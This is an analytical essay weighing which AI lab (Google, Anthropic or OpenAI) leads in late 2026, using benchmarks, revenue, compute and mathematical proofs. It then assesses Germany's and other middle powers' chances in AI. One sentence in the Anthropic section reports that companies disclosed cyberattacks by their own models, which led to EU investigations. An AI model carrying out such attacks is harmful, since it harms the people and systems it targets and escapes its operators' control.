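Google was slow for most of 2026, as its critics said. Two of Reuters' sources said that shortages of computing power and disagreements between Gemini's many project leaders had left coding with too few resources. Four blamed bureaucracy for slow releases. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its researchers still ran short, partly because its cloud business wanted the same chips. Current and former staff also described overlapping coding teams and early restrictions on using Gemini to write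 Google's software.

By late September, some of Google's supporters had given up on the company. In *Nothing is on Fire at Google*, published on 29 September, Dias (2026) describes having bet on Google for years and now seeing signs of complacency. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis reported that Google was back among the top three labs.

The Gemini 4 models are far better at coding than their predecessors, but they don't lead everywhere.

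| Test | Google's model | Google's score | A leading rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 4 (command-line tasks) | Argon | 57% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 64% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | Argon | 55.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | Argon | 78% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 71% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Neon | 65.2% | Claude Opus 5.5, higher |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Neon | 58.6, first place | All lower |

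Gemini 4 Argon scored 57% on Terminal Bench 4, up from 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro seven months earlier. ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* notes that the FrontierSWE figures come from Google's own published results. Google had little reason to publish an unflattering score unless it was accurate. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon came out in November and was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reports that Neon trailed Opus 5.5 on two coding tests, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* gives Neon's Terminal-Bench 4.1 score.

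Benchmarks may somewhat overstate Google's strength. Before Gemini 4 launched, some employees told Bloomberg that it did worse in real work than on tests, especially in designing the visible parts of apps and websites. Google denied this, and another employee said that most staff considered the model at the frontier. After the launch, Pichai still acknowledged to Kantrowitz, in the interview *Sundar Pichai*, that there were "pockets" of coding where Google needed to improve.

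Google has therefore caught up in coding, or very nearly, which is consistent with the resource argument, but the recovery took more than half a year. The argument's weakest premise may be that the contest will be long. A company can recover from several such delays over a decade, but if AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, Google might lose the contest because of one badly timed delay.

### Anthropic: a small lead grows

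1. AI is taking over more and more of the work of AI research, and much of that work is writing and running code.
2. Anthropic concentrated on coding early, and businesses now spend more on its models than on any rival's.
3. It has an unusually strong staff for its size and the best-documented acceleration of its own research.
4. Each Claude model therefore helps Anthropic build the next one sooner, and a small lead grows.

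These advantages reinforce one another. Programmers' spending on Claude funds compute, and their usage shows Anthropic where the model fails. Anthropic uses the compute and usage data to train a better coding model, which speeds up its own researchers and attracts more programmers. Pichai's explanation of Google's trouble in coding supports this account, because he said Google lacked the kind of usage data that Anthropic's coding tool produces. He had a motive to blame missing data rather than bad management, but no motive to flatter a competitor.

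Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on language models accessed through an API (a connection for software), close to double OpenAI's share, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, and leaves out most of Google's business AI, which Google bundles with its office software and cloud services. Anthropic's share of all business spending on AI must be lower, though its lead over OpenAI in API spending is probably real.

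Evidence about talent is thinner. Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and Fortune reported on 1 December that Dario Amodei asks new hires to tell rival companies why they rejected their offers. Both suggest that Anthropic is an attractive employer, but no one has measured the quality of the three companies' staff in a way that allows comparison.

The rankings do not show Anthropic's lead over OpenAI growing. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by 0.8 points on Epoch's index. By late November, the two companies' best public models were level at about 174, according to Michael Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026). Each had gained about 12 points, nearly a year's progress at the usual pace, so OpenAI sped up at least as much as Anthropic did.

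These scores also help explain why Anthropic's version of the index gives Fable 5.2 as much as 179.4. Epoch's figure of 174 is six points above the earlier trend, so progress accelerated in the autumn. But Anthropic's version scores its own model about five points higher than Epoch's does, and OpenAI's only about two points higher.

Faster research doesn't widen a lead of zero, so the argument has to rely on Anthropic's unreleased models. These may give Anthropic a hidden lead, but nobody has published comparable scores for the models that OpenAI and Google are holding back.

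Anthropic's competitors are automating research too. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google's developers had seen a steep improvement since they began to use Argon, and that AI agents now work alongside researchers in several parts of model development. He added that Google was still "pretty far" from doing research without people. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has pushed for more resources for AI that improves itself. Anthropic's lead will grow only if its research speeds up more than its competitors' does, and METR's estimates leave that in doubt.

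Anthropic's growth depends on computing power rented from companies that also compete with it, and one of them, SpaceXAI, could cancel its contract in 2027. Google, another large supplier, has good reasons not to cut Anthropic off. Anthropic owes it more than $100 billion, and Google owns shares in Anthropic.

A less dramatic risk is that Google puts its own lab first when chips are short. Pichai told Kantrowitz that the cloud business gives up revenue "at any given moment" so that Google can train frontier models. Anthropic is one of the customers waiting for those chips. Late deliveries would slow research automation at Anthropic, since AI systems that do research need compute to run.

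Anthropic has asked the leading labs to slow down together, but whether that would stop a lead from growing depends on the terms. When Anthropic holds back a release, as it did with Mythos between February and June, it loses revenue and falls in public rankings, but its own researchers can presumably keep using the model. Only a limit on training or on the use of AI for research would stop the lead from growing, and Anthropic is unlikely to accept such a limit unless other labs do too.

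Governments can interrupt Anthropic's sales quickly, as the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports that the European Commission has decided to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI after the companies disclosed cyberattacks by their models. A long suspension would remove the revenue that the whole argument for Anthropic relies on. OpenAI faces much the same risk in Europe, so the investigations favour Google over both companies.

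### OpenAI: ahead where it counts

1. The companies' strongest models are the ones they haven't released, and those models will determine who builds more advanced AI first.
2. OpenAI used more compute than any other lab at the end of 2025, by the best estimate, and has the most users.
3. Its models settled famous mathematical problems in 2026, which shows an ability that public rankings miss.
4. OpenAI is therefore ahead where it counts, even when another company has the top public model.

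OpenAI's pretraining losses, which Parekh read off a chart OpenAI published, add to this case. Lower losses are better. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI's models barely improved on it for nearly three years. In 2026 the loss fell from 0.87 for GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The unreleased model is at 0.73. Total progress in 2026 was about five times that of the previous three years.

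Pachocki links these falls to new abilities. For example, fluent conversation arrived with GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99, and useful coding at about 0.87. Nobody predicted which ability would appear at which level. Pachocki expects another step at around 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody knows what ability it will bring. If he is right, a company that keeps lowering its loss will be first to discover abilities that no benchmark yet measures.

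Solutions to open mathematical problems are good evidence of how strong a company's unreleased models are, because no one can train a model on an answer that doesn't exist and a computer can check the proof. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It released 706 more results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

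On 4 December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of the four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly. OpenAI built a counterexample, and the proof-checking language Lean accepted it, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). OpenAI's six papers construct infinitely many counterexamples.

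This would be powerful evidence that OpenAI was ahead if Anthropic had nothing similar, but it does.

| Problem | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Disproved in May | None reported |
| Navier–Stokes | Solved in September | A stronger solution on 20 November |
| Riemann hypothesis | A weaker version on 6 October | The full hypothesis on 20 November |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Disproved on 4 December | Similar results, not published |

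Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released 17 million lines of Lean code, which independent mathematicians ran through several proof-checkers the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see a proof of the weaker version that OpenAI proved and called Anthropic's result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

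The contest is close, since OpenAI was usually first but Anthropic usually followed within about two months, sometimes with a stronger result. Published results may also understate Anthropic's strength. 72news.ru, citing Nature, reports that Alpöge had obtained results like OpenAI's on the Poincaré conjecture but chose not to publish them. The number of published proofs also depends partly on how much each company wants to publish and how many mathematicians it employs.

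Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, because computers can check answers in mathematics and code but mostly can't check everyday work. AI research is closer to mathematics in this respect, since researchers can often measure whether a training method works. Results in mathematics are therefore better evidence about who will automate AI research than about who will have the most useful assistant.

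They do show how little outsiders knew. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. That makes OpenAI's first premise, that the decisive models are hidden, the most convincing of the three.

The estimate that put OpenAI first in compute is a year old. Parekh puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. These totals cover different years and mix firm orders with options, so they don't show that Anthropic now has more chips, but OpenAI's advantage is probably much smaller than it was.

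OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, in September, that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Bloomberg reports that Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, though a monthly count is larger than a weekly one would be. Users bring in subscriptions, but serving them took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Pejic thinks OpenAI made a basic mistake by putting consumers before businesses. That is a fair judgement about profit, but it is less clearly right about research, because OpenAI can more easily sell whatever its next model can do to the many people who already use ChatGPT.

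**Losses and flat revenue.** OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on an adjusted basis in the third quarter. Pejic says its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, allowing for accounting differences. If Pejic used the $10.9 billion figure, Anthropic lost only about $450 million, and it made a profit on its own adjusted measure. A ratio of losses can be almost arbitrarily large when one company is close to breaking even, so the $10.9 billion is more informative. OpenAI has to raise about that much from investors or lenders every quarter until its revenue catches up.

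Pejic's figures, which run to the end of September, show both companies growing at roughly 50% a quarter. Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue barely moved between late September and late November, though OpenAI disputes this. Two flat months could be a pause before the next product or the start of a decline. The fourth-quarter figures should settle the question.

**Departures.** OpenAI has been badly hurt by departures before, when Anthropic's founders left. In 2026 it also gained people, including Shazeer from Google. No one publishes comparable figures on departures, so they are weaker evidence against OpenAI than its financial losses are. The two may be connected, which would be more serious, because a company that pays staff partly in shares finds it harder to keep them when those shares lose value.

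### Two commentators, two different contests

On 26 November Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, described a two-way race between Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 December Pejic, who writes about investing in technology, described one between Anthropic and Google.

| Measure | Parekh | Pejic |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Anthropic and OpenAI level at about 174 on Epoch's index | Expects money to buy it |
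| Revenue | $81 billion a year for Anthropic, about $70 billion for OpenAI | $17 billion in the third quarter for Anthropic, $10 billion for OpenAI |
| Valuation | About $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion, roughly equal | OpenAI's is too high to repeat on the stock market |
| Compute | Commitments of $895 billion and $750 billion | Google owns its chips and its cloud |

They hardly disagree about the facts. Parekh compares only the two labs whose public models scored highest on Epoch's index, which excludes Google because its best model was more than five points behind in September. The same method applied to Arena in late November would have included Google, which held the first three places, and excluded OpenAI.

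Pejic argues that in frontier AI, cash often translates "linearly" into model quality. If that were true, the company with the most cash and its own chips would have to be a finalist. Meta is a counterexample, and so is Anthropic, which led the rankings in June with less compute than OpenAI or Google. Pejic's claim that a company without access to capital will eventually fall behind is more plausible.

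Their sharpest difference concerns OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion. Parekh treats it as a sign of equality with Anthropic. Pejic thinks that OpenAI could not sell shares to the public at anything near that price, and would have to accept a "down round", meaning a sale at a lower valuation than the last one. A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the date. When Parekh wrote, Anthropic's market value was about 15 times its annualised revenue. At the same multiple, OpenAI would have been worth

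$1.2 trillion × 70 / 81 ≈ $1.04 trillion

which is about a sixth below its last valuation. By 1 December Anthropic's share price had risen from about $82 to more than $110. The same calculation then gives about $1.4 trillion, which is above it. Investors would probably pay less for OpenAI's revenue than for Anthropic's because of its losses, so Pejic may still be right. But the trap is not as firm as the article suggests, and it could open or close with a week's trading.

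Parekh's pairing is reasonable for the next few months, when model quality matters most, although it leaves out a company that leads on other rankings. Over several years, the ability to keep paying matters more, which favours Pejic's pairing. In June, DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) described both companies as planning to sell shares to pay for the race to superintelligence, but only Anthropic has done so.

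### What each case predicts for 2027

All three cases lead us to expect better models, higher spending and more automated research in 2027, so those developments would not help anyone choose between the cases. Each development in the table is one that only a single case leads us to expect.

| Case | Expected in 2027 | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | If investors pull back from AI, Google keeps its pace while Anthropic and OpenAI cut back | Another delay of six months or more to a flagship model |
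| Anthropic | Its lead on Epoch's index widens from one release to the next | OpenAI or Google stays within two or three points all year |
| OpenAI | Its next public models show a new ability that competitors lack for months | Its models improve mainly in mathematics and code |

Google's case also implies that it will hold first place on Epoch's index for longer than 23 days, its longest stretch as of September 2026. That should be easy for a company with Google's resources, and failing to do it in a year with four or more Gemini releases would suggest that Google can reach the frontier but not advance it.

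The argument for Anthropic leads to the most precise forecast. The two leading companies were level in November 2026. If Anthropic's research speeds up more than its rivals', a gap should open in the first half of 2027 and be clear by December. A gap of five points, or about four months of progress at the old pace, would be hard to explain by luck or release dates. A gap that opened and closed with each new model would match the pattern of the past three years.

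OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.14 between GPT-5.3-Codex, early in 2026, and the unreleased model in November, or roughly 0.015 a month. At that rate it would reach 0.70, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects a new ability, in about two months. The rate could easily slow, since nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the loss fell below 0.68 and no new ability appeared, the main reason to think that OpenAI's unreleased models put it ahead would be gone.

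If SpaceXAI cancelled its compute contract with Anthropic and Anthropic still kept up with its competitors, that would support the view that better methods and automated research matter more than chips. If Anthropic fell behind within a few months, that would be the strongest evidence yet for Google's case.

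## The arguments for Germany and other countries outside the United States and China

Germany has no frontier lab, and no German model has ever held first place on Epoch AI's index. People who still expect the country to lead in AI usually think it can build general-purpose models that compete with the best, will lead in AI for factories and engineering, or can overtake the United States and China by inventing a new kind of model. Each claim needs its own test, because Germany could fail at one and succeed at another.

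The argument for Germany in general models is based on talent. In October 2026 Ilhan Scheer, who runs the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, said its latest model showed that Germany had the talent and expertise to develop competitive models, according to cash.ch. When Aleph Alpha agreed to join the Canadian developer Cohere, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, predicted "a global AI champion", though neither he nor Scheer promised the world's best model.

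Supporters of industrial AI point to Germany's manufacturers, its research and its strict data protection. In an interview with Lüber (2021), *Ahead in basic research*, Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argued that Germany could easily keep up with the United States and China in basic research, and that its many mid-sized firms gave it a good chance of reaching the top in industrial AI. Data protection might even help, because customers need to trust complex systems.

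The case for a new kind of model comes mainly from SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation. Jano Costard, who runs its competitions, argues in a SPRIND (2026) press release that anyone who copies what the leading labs did five years ago will end up five years behind. Costard thinks it is still unclear what will follow today's language models.

### General models and the record of Aleph Alpha

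For years German media presented Aleph Alpha as Europe's answer to OpenAI. In late 2023 the company announced a funding round of more than $500 million from investors including SAP, Bosch's investment arm and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* points out that the total also included research, business and licensing commitments, so only part of it was investment in the company. Aleph Alpha's revenue that year was below €1 million, according to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*.

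In September 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever-larger language models and turned to PhariaAI, a platform on which customers can run models from other developers. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. He stepped down as chief executive in October 2025 and later left the company, which cut about 50 jobs in early 2026.

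Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their deal in April 2026, valuing the combined company at about $20 billion, and signed the final agreement in September. Cohere is the larger partner in what the companies call a merger, and it keeps its name and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez. In November the transaction was in its final stages, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will focus on research.

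Aleph Alpha has returned to training models. On 3 October 2026 it released Kolibri-1, an open-weight model for German and English. *Ein Sprachmodell für lange Texte* (Gerke, 2026) reports that the company trained it from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. Kolibri has 78.1 billion parameters but uses only about 3.5 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheap to run. China's Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model of the summer, has about 36 times as many parameters.

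Kolibri is good evidence that a German team can build a modern language model, but not that it can build a leading one. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) judged that the model was not the strongest open-weight reasoning model, and listed its advantages as German-language skill, compliance with European law and efficiency. Those are good reasons for a German ministry to buy it, but they don't bring Germany closer to the top of Epoch's index.

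A second German model supports the same reading. In July 2026 a research consortium released Soofi S, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that Soofi S beat every European "sovereign" model in the comparison and did about as well overall as conventional models with 14 to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small by frontier standards.

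Because the consortium had described its training data openly, outsiders then found that a set of practice questions included reworded questions from the test portion of the science benchmark GPQA, in English and in German translation. The consortium documented the error in a new version of its paper, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026). Soofi's published GPQA scores are therefore unreliable, though most frontier labs are less open about their training data.

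Cohere is now the closest Germany has to a contender in general models. It is raising up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, with the Schwarz Group as lead investor, partly to train what it calls "frontier-level enterprise models" (Cohere, 2026). It is still tiny compared with the leading labs. Cohere reported annual recurring revenue of $240 million for last year, and Anthropic took in that much about every 32 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Cohere has grown quickly since, but a company with a few hundred corporate customers can't pay for research on Anthropic's scale.

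Even if Cohere succeeded, it might not count as a win for Germany, so a forecast that relies on the company should say in advance which country it belongs to. Canada is buying a C$1.6 billion stake in stages tied to milestones, and Gomez says the money will keep Cohere's headquarters in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that the German government plans to buy a stake for one euro, with special rights that include commitments from Cohere to keep jobs, research and investment in Germany. Berlin is also considering a larger investment.

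### Money, chips and electricity

*Make AGI preparedness a national priority*, published in 2026 by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, calls the country "inadequately prepared" for AI that matches people at almost all cognitive tasks. Bitkom thinks such AI could arrive between 2030 and 2040 or sooner. German AI start-ups received €13.2 billion between 2013 and 2024, 2.8% of what American ones received. By Bitkom's count, the federal government plans to spend just over €1 billion of a €555 billion budget on AI outside the military, less than 0.2%. Bitkom's members would gain from higher spending, but the start-up figures come from Stanford's AI Index.

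The gap is similar for Europe as a whole. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimated that European models were six to twelve months behind the best American and Chinese ones. Excluding Google DeepMind, Europe produced three notable models in 2024, while the United States produced 40 and China 15. The European Union had nearly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% for the United States and 14% for China. These computing shares come from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputers and over-represents government-owned machines, so the true shares could be quite different.

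Expensive electricity and slow approvals make the gap hard to close. Industrial power in the EU cost 158% more than in the United States in 2023. Approval for a new data centre takes about four years on average, so a developer who applied today could probably start building around the end of 2030. If AI takes over AI research before then, as several forecasts suggest, the centre would come too late to affect the race.

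A lag of a few months can cost even Europe's most successful developer a lot of revenue. France's Mistral expected about $60 million in 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was already running at $10 billion a year. Negele and colleagues took this gap as a sign that most of the market goes to whoever has the best models, and left open whether European developers could keep financing their work. Mistral's investors are more hopeful, and in September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

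### AI for factories and engineering

Germany has a better chance in industrial AI because its companies already make the machines, cars and chemical plants that such AI would run. In *High Stakes for Middle Powers*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who studies countries without frontier labs, thinks that an industrial economy like Germany's might gain more from AI than other economies. Bitkom likewise names industrial and physical AI, along with healthcare, as possible strengths. But neither offers a measure of industrial leadership, so the claim can't be tested. Leadership could mean having the best factory robots, the most factories using AI or the highest sales of industrial software.

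The argument usually rests on factory data. A company that has recorded vibrations and defects on its production lines for 20 years has data that OpenAI can't download. European officials have expected Europe to benefit from this data since at least 2020, when the EU published its data strategy. Negele and colleagues found that it hadn't, because the data is spread across sectors and companies hardly use it. Modern training also increasingly needs simulated environments in which a model can act and see the result, so turning old sensor records into useful training material takes AI expertise that Germany is short of.

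Strict data protection rules may make German companies more trusted suppliers, as Krüger hoped, but may also leave them with worse products. In a Bitkom survey, 69% of German companies said data protection rules made it difficult to train models on enough good data, and 63% feared that the rules would drive AI companies out of the EU.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave the trust argument a stronger basis than privacy. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). A manufacturer whose production depends on a model now has a reason to prefer one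 that can keep running on German servers.

German engineering should matter most in robotics, but the best result so far came from a Google model that ran a humanoid robot on a production line with 96% success. Several SPRIND-funded teams are working on robotics and other physical AI, but they only started in July. Soofi's developers are also testing their model with industrial partners, according to *Soofi Announces Model for Industrial AI in Europe*, and they want companies to build it into their products.

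The main uncertainty is whether the best industrial AI will be a specialised product or a general model with some factory training on top. If it is specialised, German companies' knowledge of their own machines is an advantage. If it is mostly a general model, Germany will buy the most valuable part from abroad. Krüger warned in 2021 that a country in that position would become a workbench for products that others design. Google's robot suggests that the general model will win, although the evidence comes from only one production line.

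German data centres could support industrial AI without making Germany a leader in training. The Schwarz Group is spending €11 billion to €13 billion on a campus for up to 100,000 AI chips, and Deutsche Telekom runs the Munich facility where the Soofi consortium trained its model. If each Schwarz chip were as powerful as four H100s, the campus would hold up to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That is too little to compete with OpenAI in research, but plenty to run models for factories. Some factory robots also need a data centre nearby, because even a delay of milliseconds can be dangerous.

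Germany will need many more such centres. Bitkom cites studies by Deloitte and the research group KIRA that predict a shortfall of tens of billions of euros in German AI infrastructure by 2028 and 2030. Neither estimate includes the training of frontier models.

A country can also profit from AI that others invent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's economic winners* argues that the leaders in frontier models won't necessarily gain the most economically, because a country's labour market, public finances and readiness to adopt AI matter as much. This is the best version of the industrial claim, but under it Germany would lead in using AI, a reasonable goal for a manufacturing country, while others would lead in building it.

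### SPRIND's bet on a new kind of model

SPRIND's Next Frontier AI Challenge is a two-year competition worth €125 million. To enter, a team had to offer at least a tenfold improvement on some essential measure, such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to keep learning. In July 2026 an international jury chose ten teams, three from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. Their projects include models that learn from the weights of other neural networks, and AI that works directly on live measurements from machines.

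SPRIND's competition has three stages. All ten teams get up to €3 million each, up to six then get another €8 million, and up to three finalists get a further €15.5 million, for a total of up to €26.5 million per finalist. SPRIND takes no shares in return. In autumn 2028 it will help up to three winners raise €1 billion each, but this money would have to come from outside investors rather than SPRIND's budget, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*.

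The rules exclude copies of existing models, small efficiency gains and plans that rely mainly on more computing power. SPRIND reasons that European teams would certainly lose a spending contest but could win if they reached the next design before the big labs. Expertise would then matter more than money, at least for a while.

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026 alone. The table compares that with SPRIND's figures, converted at Reuters' September rate of $1.1535 to the euro.

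| Funding | In dollars | OpenAI's 2026 compute spending is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| One team's maximum grant, €26.5 million | $31 million | About 1,640 times |
| The whole challenge, €125 million | $144 million | About 350 times |
| One winner's target, €1 billion | $1.15 billion | About 43 times |
| Three winners' targets, €3 billion | $3.46 billion | About 14 times |

The challenge's entire funding would pay for about 25 hours of OpenAI's compute. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the challenge, thinks Europe needs 30 labs that can raise billion-dollar rounds. Thirty rounds of €1 billion would total about $35 billion, less than OpenAI is spending on compute this year.

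A cheaper method could make these ratios matter less, because training one model takes only a small part of a lab's budget. A run of 10^26 operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed, would in theory take a single H100 about 14 million hours. Assuming real training takes three times as many hours and a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $84 million. That is too much for a team with €26.5 million, but a winner with €1 billion could pay for several such runs.

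The tenfold improvement that SPRIND asks for may be too small. At the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI found, a tenfold improvement is worth about 15 months of ordinary progress:

log(10) / log(6) ≈ 1.29 years

Ordinary progress would improve training efficiency 36-fold over the two years of the competition, so a team that started with a tenfold advantage and made no further gains would be behind by the end. Some teams are pursuing a different kind of improvement, such as the ability to learn continuously from experience, and this comparison doesn't apply to them.

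Copying is a bigger problem for SPRIND's plan. If a German lab showed that a new design worked, OpenAI could adopt it and spend 43 times as much on it. SPRIND expects teams in the second stage to identify "technical secrets" that give them an edge, but secrets leak when staff change jobs. The precedents aren't encouraging. Google invented the Transformer, but OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, and DeepSeek, the best-known developer of cheap models, has stayed months behind the leading American models. The spending gap would stop mattering only if rivals couldn't copy the new method, or if it worked so well that extra compute added little.

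For Germany to lead this way, a new kind of model would have to replace today's by about 2028, a European team would have to build it first, that team would have to be German, and it would have to stay ahead of larger rivals. Three of SPRIND's ten teams are German, so 30% is a natural figure for the third condition. A forecaster who gave each of the others a generous 50% would get

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4%

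If those three conditions have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 20%, the result falls to about 0.1%. All these probabilities except the 30% are invented, and even 30% may be too high. Three European start-ups outside the competition, none of them German, have already raised far more than SPRIND offers. AMI Labs in Paris raised over $1 billion, Ineffable Intelligence in London $1.1 billion and Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, $650 million.

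The challenge could still be worth funding, because €125 million would be a low price for a 1% chance of a leading lab, and the research may be useful whatever happens. But the winners will emerge only in autumn 2028. Several forecasters expect AI to take over much of AI research in 2027 or 2028, and if they are right, the established labs may find the next design first.

### Buying access or building together

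Leicht long argued that "middle powers", countries with some AI industry but no place at the frontier, shouldn't try to build frontier models at all. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* calls the wish to do so the core mistake of their strategy. These countries still need strong AI, because defending themselves with weaker models than their enemies have is a security risk, so they should arrange to import strong models.

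Imports are safe only if the exporter has a reason to keep supplying them. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht therefore proposed that each country contribute something the leaders need, so that they could not easily exploit its dependence. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country could, for example, quickly approve and power new data centres in exchange for a guarantee from American companies that its users would get models at least as good as those sold commercially in the United States. Germany could also offer machine tools and other industrial goods.

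This bargain can be hard to strike. According to Leicht, the United Arab Emirates had to work so hard just to get permission to import American chips that it couldn't also ask for guaranteed access to models. Chatham House describes a more submissive option, in which a country commits fully to American or Chinese technology in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. Either arrangement depends on promises that the stronger side can break, as the events of June 2026 showed.

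Leicht has since become more ambitious, and now thinks allied democracies should also build frontier models together. Reed, who interviewed Leicht, reports an estimated cost of about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Paying for it alone would take about a fifth of Germany's federal budget. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* explains why the cost might seem worthwhile. Leicht puts the gap between the frontier and everyone else at about four months and expects it to grow. He also expects leading labs to restrict access to their best models. Countries without such models might eventually be unable to resist American demands for land or military bases.

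A rough calculation suggests that $500 billion might be enough, though only on favourable assumptions. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers, so roughly $25 billion of this year's $50 billion may go to research and training. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of leading-edge AI at between two and three and a half times a year. If OpenAI's research spending grew at those rates, four years would cost:

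25 + 50 + 100 + 200 = $375 billion, if it doubled each year

25 + 88 + 306 + 1,072 ≈ $1,490 billion, if it grew 3.5 times each year

At the lower rate the alliance could outspend OpenAI on research, but at the higher rate it would have a third of what it needed. It would also start without a frontier lab or experienced staff, and would have to buy most of its chips from American companies. The US government could stop the project by refusing to license the chips for export.

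guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, objects that the same countries could get access to American models for much less money. Each controls some input that AI needs, and together they could bargain for access. The United States might break up such an alliance by making separate deals with its members, but it could break up a joint AI project in the same way. The objection is a strong one if access is all that the countries want. It is weaker if they fear that access could be withdrawn in a crisis, since only a model of their own would protect them against that.

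Europe has less bargaining power in practice than it appears to have. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines is the clearest example, but Negele and colleagues think politics limits how far Europe could use it. They want the European Commission to order a high-level report, within months, on which capabilities Europe must control and which it can buy, and they recommend neither racing nor relying on imports. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller countries can realistically run models on their own servers and keep open-weight models as a backup, but that almost none of them can train models at the leaders' pace.

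### Other countries compared

Users of the play-money site Manifold can bet on which country other than the United States and China will be most important to AI by 2028. The probabilities on this question, *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important*, changed slightly between May and October 2025.

| Country | May 2025 | October 2025 | Main strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 30% | 32% | Google DeepMind's London lab; well-funded start-ups |
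| France | 31% | 28% | Mistral and AMI Labs |
| United Arab Emirates | 5% | 6% | Cheap energy and imported chips |
| Japan | 6% | 6% | Robotics |
| South Korea | 1.9% | 1.8% | Memory chips, which the question excludes |
| Canada | 1.6% | 1.6% | Cohere; cheap, clean power |
| Germany | 1.5% | 1.4% | Industry |

Traders gave Germany less than a twentieth of the chance they gave Britain, and also ranked it below Israel and India. The prices are over a year old and predate Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha and its new funding, which should help Canada more than Germany. Only 184 people had traded by October 2025, and the difference between 1.4% and 1.8% is meaningless at such low prices. The market is also only about which country will be third, so a country could be the clear winner and still be far behind China.

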